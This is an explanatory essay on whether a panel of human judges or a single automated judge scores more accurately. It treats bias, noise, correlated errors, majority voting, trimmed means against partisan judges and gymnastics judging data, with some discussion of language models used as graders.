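# One automated judge or a panel of people: bias, error and homogenisation in scoring

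## Bias, noise and the choice between a panel and an automated judge

Sports federations, exam boards and employers score performances, essays and applications. They can use a panel, in which several people score the same work and the organiser combines their scores, usually by taking the mean, the median, or a trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Or they can use an automated judge, a single algorithm or AI model that scores every case by the same method.

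Panels and automated judges both make two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is systematic error, which goes in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up. Noise is unwanted variation in the scores given to the same work, either between judges or by one judge on different occasions. An automated judge usually has much less noise than the individual members of a panel, which is the main reason to use one. But it may not make smaller errors than the panel as a whole, because combining the members' scores removes some of their noise, while the automated judge's bias affects everyone it scores.

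### One routine, five judges and a machine

Suppose that a gymnast performs a floor routine full of high tumbling, and that five judges score its execution out of ten. They give 8.1, 8.4, 8.3, 8.7 and 8.5, which makes a mean of 8.4. An automated judge working from camera footage gives 8.5, and would give 8.5 again if the organisers ran the same footage through it tomorrow. (These are invented figures, like all those that follow for this competition.)

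These numbers alone don't show who is wrong. That requires a reference score, the best available estimate of the correct score. A group of senior judges might produce one by watching the routine in slow motion, from several angles and without a time limit. In this example, they settle on 8.2.

The five judges' errors are then −0.1, +0.2, +0.1, +0.5 and +0.3, and the error of their mean is +0.2. Averaging has cancelled much of the judges' individual error, so the fourth judge's extra half-point adds only 0.1 to the result. It cannot cancel the shared error, the part that all the judges have in common. Perhaps all five sat on the same side of the floor and missed a step on landing. With only five scores, some of the remaining 0.2 may also be due to which judges happened to be on the panel that day. Adding more judges of the same sort would reduce this chance error but not the shared error.

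Shared error and bias overlap but are not the same. A pillar that blocks every judge's view of one landing causes a shared error on that routine, which may never recur. If all the judges score famous gymnasts too high at every competition, their shared error is also a bias.

The machine's error on this routine is +0.3. One routine cannot show whether that is a bias, but it probably is, because the machine will use the same method next time. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. The biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, as they might if the rifle had a bent sight, so an onlooker could predict where the next shot will go. The noisy team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye, which gives the onlooker no basis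 for a prediction.

### Three kinds of noise, and what one judge does to them

*Noise* divides noise into three kinds. A second routine, slow and lyrical, helps to show them. Its reference score is also 8.2.

| | Tumbling routine | Lyrical routine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Judge 2 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Judge 3 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Judge 4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Judge 5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
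| Panel mean | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Automated judge | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Reference score | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Level noise is the variation in how severe judges are on average. Across all routines, judge 1 averages 8.1 and judge 5 averages 8.6. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute level noise from a table like this one, as the standard deviation of the judges' averages.

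Stable pattern noise is the difference in how judges react to particular cases. Judges 3 and 4 are equally generous overall, but judge 3 prefers the lyrical routine and judge 4 prefers the tumbling routine. *Noise* describes a courtroom judge who is generally harsher than colleagues but relatively lenient toward white-collar criminals.

Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's scores from day to day, with mood, fatigue or the weather. The table cannot show it because each judge scored each routine only once. Judge 3's 8.7 may reflect a lasting taste for lyrical work or just a good mood that afternoon, and finding out which would require Judge 3 to score the same video again.

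When one automated judge scores everyone, level noise disappears because there is no second judge to be more or less severe. The automated judge can still score everyone too low or too high. This bias is fairly harmless in a contest, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking. It matters more when scores are compared with a fixed threshold such as a pass mark, though even then an organiser with reference scores can subtract it.

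Occasion noise also disappears if the judge is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony says the judgments stay the same "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". A software update in mid-season is in effect a new judge. Generative language models, which now grade a good deal of text, often change their verdicts on the same input even without an update, so an organiser who uses one reintroduces some occasion noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists this variation across repeated trials as a source of uncertainty separate from the model's systematic bias.

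Replacing a panel with a single automated judge turns pattern noise into bias. The machine in the table marks tumbling up by 0.3 and lyrical work down by 0.3. If one judge out of five had that preference, it would move the panel's mean by 0.06 each way, and a colleague with the opposite preference might cancel even that, as judges 3 and 4 do for each other. When the only judge has it, every lyrical gymnast starts 0.6 behind every tumbler. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) states the general rule for doctors' judgments, that a psychological bias counts as statistical bias if most judges share it and as noise if it differs from judge to judge. With only one judge, all its lasting quirks count as bias because there are no other judges to differ from it.

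The averages in the last column don't show this. The automated judge's average is correct, at 8.2, and the panel's is 0.2 too high, yet only the panel correctly scores the two gymnasts as equal. It would be just as easy to invent figures that favour the automated judge. If all five judges loved tumbling, averaging their scores would not reduce the effect of that preference, and a well-built system might not have it.

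An automated judge often gets its quirks from people. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, notes that a machine-learning model picks up whatever regularities its training examples contain, including those of the people who made them. A sentencing model that learned only from the harshest judges would carry their harshness into every case. The review concludes that one can see such models as reducing noise "at the cost of increasing statistical bias".

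A bias can also affect more people when it is built into an automated system. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a paper on automation in policing, contrasts the "retail bias" of one official with the "wholesale bias" of a system that a whole organisation must use. Its example is a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. At twelve cases a day for 250 working days, this bias affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may manage to get a different caseworker. The same bias in compulsory software can affect everyone the organisation serves.

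### Disagreement as a warning

The panel's scores for the tumbling routine ran from 8.1 to 8.7, so the organiser can tell, without knowing the correct score, that at least one judge must be off by 0.3 or more. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with the back of a shooting target. Someone who sees only the holes, and not the bull's-eye, can tell which team scattered its shots but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

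The automated judge scores the routine 8.5, and would give the same score if it ran the footage a hundred times. When a panel's scores vary widely, the organiser has a reason to look at the routine again. A single automated score gives no such warning, because it looks the same whether the machine read the routine correctly or mistook one element for another. Some systems attach a confidence figure, but it comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) in effect uses a panel of language-model judges, and estimates how far to trust a decision from the variation between judges and between altered versions of the input.

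*Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* summarises the argument of *Noise* as saying that inconsistency shows there is error somewhere, but consistency does not rule it out. Five judges who all missed the same step will agree. Judges will also agree if they talk before they score, though the error may well remain. Sibony's example in McKinsey Quarterly is a meeting where the boss gives an estimate first and everyone else drifts toward it.

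Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that discrimination might be easier to detect and eliminate when results follow directly from one algorithm's ranking. If an automated judge consistently scores lyrical routines 0.3 too low, an auditor with enough reference scores could discover this, and the developer could then correct it for everyone at once. Retraining five judges with different tastes is harder. But the audit needs many cases, and someone has to think of comparing lyrical routines with the rest. The correction also comes too late for a gymnast who has already lost a medal because of the bias.

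### Two meanings of homogenisation

A common complaint about automated judging is that it homogenises. The word covers two effects, which need separate names.

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same result from every decision-maker more often than they would if the decisions were independent. An applicant whom one employer's software marks down can try another employer, but will get the same low mark if that employer runs the same software. The extreme case is systemic rejection, where every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists several other names for much the same worry, including "systemic exclusion" and "algorithmic blackballing". The suspected cause is usually monoculture, in which many separate decisions come from the same algorithm or from closely similar ones.

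Convergence of work means that the performances or texts people produce grow more alike because everyone makes them to suit the same judge. If the machine in the example rewards tumbling, coaches have a reason to cut the lyrical passages. Standaert (2026), in *AI is coming to Olympic judging*, raises this concern for snowboarding and freestyle skiing, where riders prize style and risk and critics doubt that an automated system could handle a new trick.

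Outcome homogenisation and convergence can each occur without the other. Ten employers that use the same screening program can all reject the same person while the applications they receive stay as varied as before. A sport with a single world federation has no second decision-maker whose results could match the first one's, but its routines can still converge, including under human judges with a detailed rulebook. An investigator looking for outcome homogenisation needs the results that the same people got from several decision-makers, while one looking for convergence needs the work itself, over several seasons.

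### Measuring a fact and judging quality

Some scoring decisions concern physical facts, such as whether a tennis ball touched the line or the angle of a gymnast's legs in a leap. A better instrument can settle these, and judges who disagree about them cannot all be right. Others are judgements of quality, such as whether a routine was expressive or an essay argued its point well. Competent judges may differ over these because they weigh things differently, and no instrument will settle their disagreement. *Noise* similarly distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true answer, from evaluative ones. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that there may be no true value to compare evaluative judgements with.

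This affects what counts as noise, because noise is defined as *unwanted* variation and some variation is welcome. Kahneman told Evan Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), on how to check language models that grade text, likewise tries to separate raters' mistakes from differences that carry "meaningful signal". Judges 3 and 4 may disagree because their sport has never decided how much lyricism is worth. A single automated judge would end that disagreement by applying one answer, possibly one that nobody chose on purpose. The Michigan reviewer raises the same problem in sentencing, asking whose sentences the model should treat as ideal if some judges are lenient and others are average.

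The reference score also differs, because it comes from a more accurate instrument for an angle and from more people for artistry. Kejriwal and colleagues point out that when the "ground truth" is itself a set of human answers, it is doubtful whether a person who departs from it is wrong. An automated judge that learned from panel scores predicts what score a panel would give. It may do this very well, including reproducing the errors that panel members share, and a test against more panel scores would count those shared errors as accuracy.

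Most real scores mix measurement and judgement. Fujitsu developed its judging system with the international gymnastics federation for a sport in which, Standaert says, artistic expression is central and AI has difficulty accounting for it. Even the parts that AI can measure require some judgement. Standaert warns that AI can be "too exact" and penalise a leg that is a few degrees out of line when no human eye would notice. Cameras can measure the angle, but somebody first has to decide how many degrees should bring a deduction of a tenth of a point.

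### The case for each side

The case for the automated judge starts from equal treatment, the principle that a score should not depend on who sat on the panel or how tired they were. Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise. Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that implicit biases can do most harm in unstructured human decisions, and that an algorithm removes this source of bias if its builders get the objective and the data right. Getting both right is hard, but it is easiest for physical facts.

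The case for an automated judge is also stronger when the alternative is one person per case rather than a panel. Vasant Dhar's review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of two felons who both deserve five years but get three and seven, so both sentences are wrong even though their average is right. An exam board that gives each script to a single marker has the same problem, since giving one candidate too high a mark doesn't compensate another whose mark is too low.

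The case for a panel is that its members' separate errors partly cancel on the same piece of work, their disagreement identifies doubtful scores, and no single taste decides what counts as good. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman write that the human deciders whom one system can replace each have their own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary". Averaging their scores protects people from the worst criteria, especially where quality is in dispute and the judges really do differ. Five judges with the same schooling and prejudices offer much less protection at five times the cost of one, and without a reference score, no one could tell their close agreement from accuracy.

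## Calculating which makes the smaller error

Whether a panel or an automated judge comes closer to the reference score depends on how large each judge's errors are, how strongly the judges' errors correlate, how many judges are on the panel, and how often the machine repeats its mistakes. The answer can also change with the number of events and how the organiser uses the scores.

### Bias squared plus variance

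The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error. A judge's error on each case is its score minus the reference score, and the mean squared error is the average of the squares of these errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. It also gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 0.1.

This measure splits exactly into bias and noise. Call the judge's average error b; this is the bias. Any single error e equals b plus a remainder, e − b, and its square is

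e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)²

Over many cases the remainders average zero, because b is the average error, so the middle term disappears. The average of the last term is the variance. That leaves

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Taking the square root converts the figure back to points. From here on, a judge's "error" means this root, which is roughly how far off the judge's scores typically are.

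Suppose the developer in the floor competition has retrained the automated judge, and it now scores every tumbling routine 0.15 too high and every lyrical routine 0.15 too low. On lyrical routines its bias is −0.15 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error is 0.0225 and its error is 0.15. If the two styles are pooled in equal numbers, the bias is zero and the variance is 0.0225. The mean squared error has not changed, but all of it now looks like noise, although the machine has none. A vendor could therefore report that this machine shows no average bias, even though every score it gives is wrong by 0.15.

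Suppose each of the five human judges has an error of 0.30 and no consistent bias. Each judge alone is then half as accurate as the machine.

### What averaging removes

To keep the algebra simple, assume that every judge's errors have the same spread s, here 0.30, and that the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r. When r is 0, knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, all the judges make the same error every time.

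The variance of a sum of errors is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair of judges. With n judges there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². The panel's score is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the mean = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

For five judges with r = 0.2, this is 0.09 × (0.2 + 0.16) = 0.0324, and the square root is 0.18. The panel's error is much smaller than one judge's, but larger than the machine's on a single routine.

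As the panel grows, the shared error, r × s², stays the same, and only the rest of the formula, (1 − r) × s²/n, shrinks.

A more intuitive way to put the same result is to ask how many fully independent judges would be as accurate. A panel of m independent judges has variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the panel's variance gives the effective number of judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with r = 0.2 count as 5/1.8, or about 2.8. However large n becomes, m never exceeds 1/r, which is 5 here.

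| Judges on the panel | Panel's error if r = 0.2 | Effective number | Panel's error if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 3.5 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 0.13 | 5.0 | 0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources give as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. People who use language models as graders have returned to this idea because they often poll several models to improve on one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent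 judges, and no number of similarly correlated models could have counted as more than about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight models at 3.5 independent judges. Treating those ten votes as independent would understate the variance of their average by a factor of about 2.85.

The assumption of equal judges matters too. In Kohli's tests the best single model matched or beat the whole panel, whereas in *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 set-ups worth only 2.6 independent judges still beat every one of their members. A low effective number doesn't by itself make a panel useless. If one member is much more accurate than the others, though, a plain average may dilute the best score with worse ones. (Finding out which member that is requires reference scores.)

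### One event, then ten

How many judges would it take to match the machine on a single routine? Write a for the machine's error and set the panel's variance equal to a². Solving for n gives

n = (1 − r)/(a²/s² − r)

which is 0.8/(0.25 − 0.2) = 16 judges. A slightly better machine, with an error of 0.13, would beat a panel of any size, because the judges' shared error alone comes to 0.134.

This answer is very sensitive to r. Five judges would match the machine if r were 0.0625, but no number of judges would if r were 0.25. An organiser therefore can't settle the question by guessing that the judges are "fairly independent", because that phrase could plausibly describe either value.

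The same comparison can also be used to calculate how many people the machine is worth. This is the smallest number of human raters whose average would track the general opinion as well as the machine does. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) uses this measure under the name "rater equivalence". The machine in the example is worth four independent judges or sixteen of the real ones. But if the machine has copied people's shared errors, this measure, too, counts them as accuracy.

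So far the machine has the smaller error, but averaging scores over a season can reverse this. Suppose each gymnast competes in ten events, with five new judges at each, and the federation averages the ten results.

If the judges' shared error is new each time (a bad viewing angle in one hall, say), all of the panel's error behaves like noise from event to event. Over ten events, the error in a gymnast's average falls to 0.18/√10, or about 0.06. The panel's error is already smaller than the automated judge's after two events.

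If the shared error persists because judges everywhere underrate this gymnast's style, only their separate errors average out. The variance is then 0.018 + 0.0144/10 = 0.0194, which gives an error of about 0.14. The panel still has the smaller error, but only from the fourth event, and the difference is too small to justify choosing a panel on that ground alone.

The machine's error stays at 0.15 for a lyrical gymnast, whose style it misreads in the same way all season, so the federation learns no more about that gymnast's merit from ten events than from one. If the machine's mistakes came instead from something that changes from event to event, such as which camera another person happened to block, its error would average out to about 0.05 over ten events, and the machine would have the smaller error over the season as well.

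Each event also needs a new panel. If the same five people judge all ten events, their individual tastes persist along with their shared ones, and in the worst case the panel's error stays at 0.18. The single-event figure applies to a candidate who sits one exam once, because there are no further sittings over which errors could cancel.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Some panels vote instead of scoring, such as on whether a gymnast completed a turn or whether an applicant should get an interview. Majority voting then takes the place of averaging, and the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, describes when it reduces error. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's chance of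 being right approaches certainty. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

How far to trust a particular verdict depends on the margin of the vote. In an example from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 94% of the time overall. When they split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

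Independence is the weak point, and secret voting does not guarantee it, because judges who never speak to each other can still see the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared training and concepts, and heat or noise in the room among the common causes that push voters' errors in the same direction.

Suppose that each judge has an 80% chance of being right on four turns out of five, but only a 30% chance on the fifth, when the lighting misleads everyone. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. A larger panel can never do much better than 80%, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the badly lit turns. A machine that is right 82% of the time would therefore beat a panel of any size. Dietrich and Spiekermann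 (2012) proved a jury theorem of this more modest kind, which they summarise as saying that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

The error correlation in this example is about 0.19, close to the gymnastics judges' 0.2. But the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose instead that the lighting is fine, but each judge has a 45% chance of copying the head judge, who is also right 70% of the time. The correlation is again about 0.2. Now the majority of five is right about 76% of the time, and a huge panel is right only 70% of the time, because its majority nearly always agrees with the head judge. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit the economist Serguei Kaniovski with the general point that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can have very different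 majority accuracy. The effective number of judges gives the exact variance of an average score, but it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.

Kohli's nine language models show how large the shortfall can be. If they had erred independently, given how hard the questions were, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

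### Rankings and pass marks

An error in a score does not always change a decision. Four gymnasts in the example have reference scores between 7.90 and 8.30, and anyone who scores at least 8.00 qualifies for the next round. The table compares a judge who gives everyone 0.15 too much with the retrained machine, which gives tumblers 0.15 too much and lyrical gymnasts 0.15 too little.

| Gymnast | Reference score | Everyone +0.15 | Tumbling +0.15, lyrical −0.15 |
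|---|---|---|---|
| A (lyrical) | 8.30 | 8.45 | 8.15 |
| B (tumbling) | 8.20 | 8.35 | 8.35 |
| C (lyrical) | 8.10 | 8.25 | 7.95 |
| D (tumbling) | 7.90 | 8.05 | 8.05 |

Both judges have an error of exactly 0.15. The equal offset leaves the order unchanged, but D qualifies without deserving to. The offset that varies by style moves B ahead of A into first place and D ahead of C, and D qualifies while C does not.

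Educational testing has standard names for this distinction. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* calls the error that matters for comparing people relative error, and the error that matters against a fixed threshold absolute error. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains that absolute error is never smaller than relative error, because it includes all of relative error plus the general severity of the raters and the general difficulty of the tasks.

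A judge's severity leaves a ranking unaffected only if that judge scores everyone. Exam boards usually divide the scripts among many markers, so a candidate who gets a harsh one loses places as well as marks. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* applies the same distinction to observers' ratings of student teachers. Every student teacher was rated on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions does not count towards relative error, but differences between raters do, because different people had different raters.

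For a contest, the organiser should subtract each judge's average error over the whole field before calculating s and r, because a panel's generosity to everybody on a given day raises both figures without harming the ranking. For a pass mark, the organiser has to leave that average error in.

With enough reference scores, an organiser could correct the offset for each style, which in the example would remove all of the machine's error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly concludes that correcting the bias of a language model that grades text requires a set of cases labelled by people. After this correction, many machine judgments can give an estimate with less variance than a few human ones.

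### When one judge of five is partisan

All this assumes the judges are trying to be accurate. A judge who wants a compatriot to win adds an error on purpose, and its effect depends on how the organiser combines the scores. *Statistical Inference* (2016) describes the trimmed mean as a compromise between the mean, which a single score can move by any amount, and the median, which ignores most changes in the scores.

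The tumbling routine from the first table received 8.1, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 and 8.7. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the top and bottom scores, are all 8.4. If the judge who gave 8.5 came from the gymnast's country and gave 9.5 instead, the mean would rise by 0.20 to 8.60 and the trimmed mean by only 0.07 to 8.47, while the median would stay at 8.4.

If the cheating judge had added only 0.3, for a score of 8.8, the mean would have risen to 8.46, but the trimmed mean would still have risen to 8.47. Trimming removes the 8.8, but the honest 8.7 that it would otherwise have removed now counts instead. The median can also be more affected than the mean. If the judge who gave the middle score of 8.4 had added 0.3, the median would have risen by 0.1, more than the mean.

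Averages over many routines are a better basis for choosing a rule. The next table uses the example's judges (s = 0.30, r = 0.2), with errors assumed to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| Rule | Error with five honest judges | Average gain from a bonus of 0.3 | Average gain from a bonus of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.197 | 0.052 | 0.08 |

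Against a large bonus, the trimmed mean and the median are clearly better, and under either rule the gain cannot grow much beyond what the table shows. Against a small bonus, all three rules perform nearly the same. This is because if all five judges added the same small amount, each rule would raise the score by that amount, so each judge accounts for a fifth of the increase on average, whatever the rule.

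When everyone is honest, this protection makes the combined score less precise. Hedden and Raghavan note that the mean is the best way to combine scores with normally distributed errors. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) puts the median's efficiency in large samples at about 64%, so a median of 100 scores is about as precise as a mean of 64. With five scores, the median's efficiency is about 70% and the trimmed mean's is 88%. The loss looks smaller in the table because the errors there include shared error, which no rule reduces.

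Partisan judges seem mostly to give bonuses small enough to survive trimming. In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) calculated that when a figure-skating judge favours a compatriot by the median amount, a nine-judge trimmed mean keeps about 97% of the effect the bonus would have on a plain mean. Even at the 95th percentile, it keeps 87.5%. They also rescored the 2026 Olympic ice dance event with every panel that the draw could have produced, and a different couple won in 45% to 57% of the redraws. Honest disagreement alone would have changed the winner in 32% to 34%. In the men's and pairs events, where the champions had won by more than ten points, no redraw changed the winner. Liu and Shen would rather keep the leading skaters' federations off the panel than rely on trimming.

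Trimming could still help by changing how judges behave. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freeski halfpipe, which began dropping the highest and lowest scores in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, on a 100-point scale. Afterwards the gap was 0.125, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results sheet shows which scores were deleted, so the risk of looking biased may deter judges from favouring compatriots. But the fall of 0.24 is not statistically significant over the whole sample, and the sport also enlarged its panels and later introduced an automatic alert for outlying scores. The result is encouraging, but I would not rely on it when designing a panel.

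*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) shows that a trimming rule fails when there are more corrupted scores than it discards at each end, because the corrupted scores can then shift the result by any amount. On a panel of five, the usual trimmed mean fails with two partisans and the median with three. An automated judge has no nationality to favour, but if it does favour someone, trimming cannot correct the bias because there is only one score.

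### What to measure

To make the comparison with real numbers, a decision-maker needs:

- **Reference scores** for a sample of cases, with enough of each style or group to calculate errors separately.
- **The panel's bias**, overall and for each style or group. The example set it to zero, but if it is not, its square adds to the panel's variance.
- **The spread of each judge's errors (s) and the error correlation (r)**, both calculated from errors and not from raw scores. Raw scores move together simply because some routines are better than others. The next section deals with the values that people have found in practice.
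- **The machine's error**, again by style or group, and its variation if it scores the same case twice.
- **How much of each side's error persists** when the same person comes back, and how many results go into the final decision.
- **The number of judges** that the organiser can afford, and whether the same judges score everyone.
- **The use of the scores**: a ranking or a pass mark, the usual gap between neighbouring competitors, and how many people fall close to the threshold.
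- **The number of judges with a stake in the result**, and the size of the bonus they typically give.

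## Measuring how much of a human panel's error cancels

The comparison between the panel and the machine used assumed values for each judge's error (0.30) and the correlation between judges' errors (0.2). For a real panel, the organiser has to estimate both. This requires building reference scores, calculating each judge's errors, separating general severity from reactions to particular cases, estimating the error correlation, and testing for favouritism. Most of the evidence comes from sport, where researchers can often see every judge's score. Even in sport, researchers know much more about errors that differ between judges than about errors that judges share.

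### Building a reference score

Gymnastics officials call the reference score a control score. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) describes how the international federation's technical committees produce one by reviewing video after a competition. A committee may use two to seven reviewers. Some committees average the reviewers' scores, and others talk until they agree. The reviewers may be friends with the judges they are checking, and may already know those judges' marks.

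A reviewer who knows the original mark may score closer to it, and the reference score then contains part of the error it is meant to measure. Reviewers should therefore score separately, before they see any of the panel's marks.

In *An Efficient Method to Evaluate and Enhance Sport Judges' Performance During Competition*, León-Prados and Ramos average three expert scores for each acrobatic gymnastics routine, two from the senior jury that oversees the judging and one from the panel's chair. If the three scores are too far apart, the experts have to judge the routine again on video. The permitted gap is 0.1 for routines worth at least 9.5 and rises to 0.6 for those worth about 7, because judges disagree more about weaker routines. This check catches a lapse by one expert but not a mistake that all three make. The average is also not fully independent of the panel under test, because the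 chair belongs to it.

Errors in the reference scores also distort the estimated correlation between judges' errors. Suppose the reference scores have an error of 0.10, unrelated to the judges' errors. Every judge then appears to share that error on each routine, which raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.28. If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the panel, those mistakes drop out of the comparison and the estimate is too low. Underestimating the correlation does more harm than overestimating it, because it makes the panel look better than it is.

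### From errors to a correlation

The average of a judge's errors shows how severe or generous the judge is, and subtracting it leaves the judge's reactions to particular cases. For the first example's five judges and two routines, this gives:

| | Average error | Remainder, tumbling | Remainder, lyrical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Judge 3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
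| Judge 4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Judge 5 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Panel mean | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The panel's entire error of +0.2 is general generosity, so it does no harm in this contest. The remainders cancel exactly here, although real ones won't.

Two routines are also far too few to show whether judge 3 likes lyrical work or misread these two performances. To find out, the organiser would compare judge 3's remainders over many routines of each style.

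The organiser can then estimate the correlation by comparing every pair of judges on the cases they both scored. A quicker method also works when the members of the panel change. Let V be the variance of the panel mean's error and s² the average variance of a single judge's error. Rearranging the formula for the variance of the mean gives

r = (nV/s² − 1)/(n − 1)

With five judges, V = 0.0324 and s² = 0.09, this is (1.8 − 1)/4 = 0.2.

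Estimating the correlation requires many cases. If the true correlation is 0.2 and the errors are roughly normal, an estimate from a panel of five with 50 reference scores could easily fall anywhere from 0.07 to 0.33. That range is too wide to show whether a larger panel could ever match the machine in the earlier example. With 500 cases, the likely range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24.

### Why the panel's own average cannot be the reference

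Each judge's error needs to be measured against reference scores, even though these take time and money to collect and the panel's average is free. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so measuring against the panel's average would make the panel's own error zero by definition, however wrong the panel was.

The correlation becomes meaningless too. If the deviations add up to zero on every routine, the variance of their sum is also zero. For n judges with equal variances v and an average covariance c between pairs, this means that

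n × v + n(n − 1) × c = 0

so the average correlation, c/v, is −1/(n − 1). For five judges it is −0.25, whether they are fully independent or make almost identical mistakes.

Each judge also looks more accurate. In the running example, each judge's error would appear to be 0.24 instead of 0.30, and the shared error of 0.134 would not show up. Leaving a judge's own score out of the average doesn't solve this, because it only multiplies that judge's deviations by n/(n − 1), or 1.25 for a panel of five. The median has the same weakness, because it is wrong when most of the judges are wrong in the same direction.

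Comparing judges with one another is still a good way to find one who is harsh, erratic or partisan, but it can't show how much error is left after averaging their scores.

### Gymnastics judges from 2013 to 2016

Mercier and Heiniger analysed about 118,000 marks for some 18,500 performances at 21 international and continental competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. Most were execution marks, which each judge gives out of ten. The federation did not have dependable control scores for every routine, so the researchers used the median of all available marks. Their figures therefore measure how far judges were from the consensus, which may not be the correct score.

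This distance depends heavily on the quality of the routine. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) puts the typical error in men's artistic gymnastics at 0.31 for a routine worth 7.0, 0.24 at 8.0, 0.15 at 9.0 and 0.09 at 9.5. A poor routine contains more faults to miss or interpret differently. The apparatus also matters. In *Judging the judges*, a 2023 interview with Olympics.com, Mercier said that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is normal for a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but that giving 9.5 for a vault worth 9.1 would be outrageous.

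A single figure for a judge's error is therefore too crude. Mercier and Heiniger divide each error by the typical error for that apparatus and level of performance, then take the root mean square of the results. A perfect judge gets 0 on this scale and an average judge about 1. A judge who is always off by 0.15 would get about 0.5 on men's routines worth 7.0 and about 1.7 on those worth 9.5. A machine with a constant error of 0.15 would likewise look better than an individual judge on weak routines and worse on the routines that win medals.

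If the judges' errors were independent, averaging seven marks would reduce the typical error at 8.0 from 0.24 to about 0.09. This is a best case, because measuring errors against the median has already removed much of the error the judges share.

Mercier says in Eurasia Review's *Judging The Gymnastics Judges* that a few judges are consistently two to three times as accurate as their peers. Officials may not be able to identify them in advance. The federation hand-picked "reference judges" and gave their marks extra weight when those marks differed enough from the rest of the panel's. Mercier and Heiniger found that these judges were no more accurate than the others and recommended ending their extra power.

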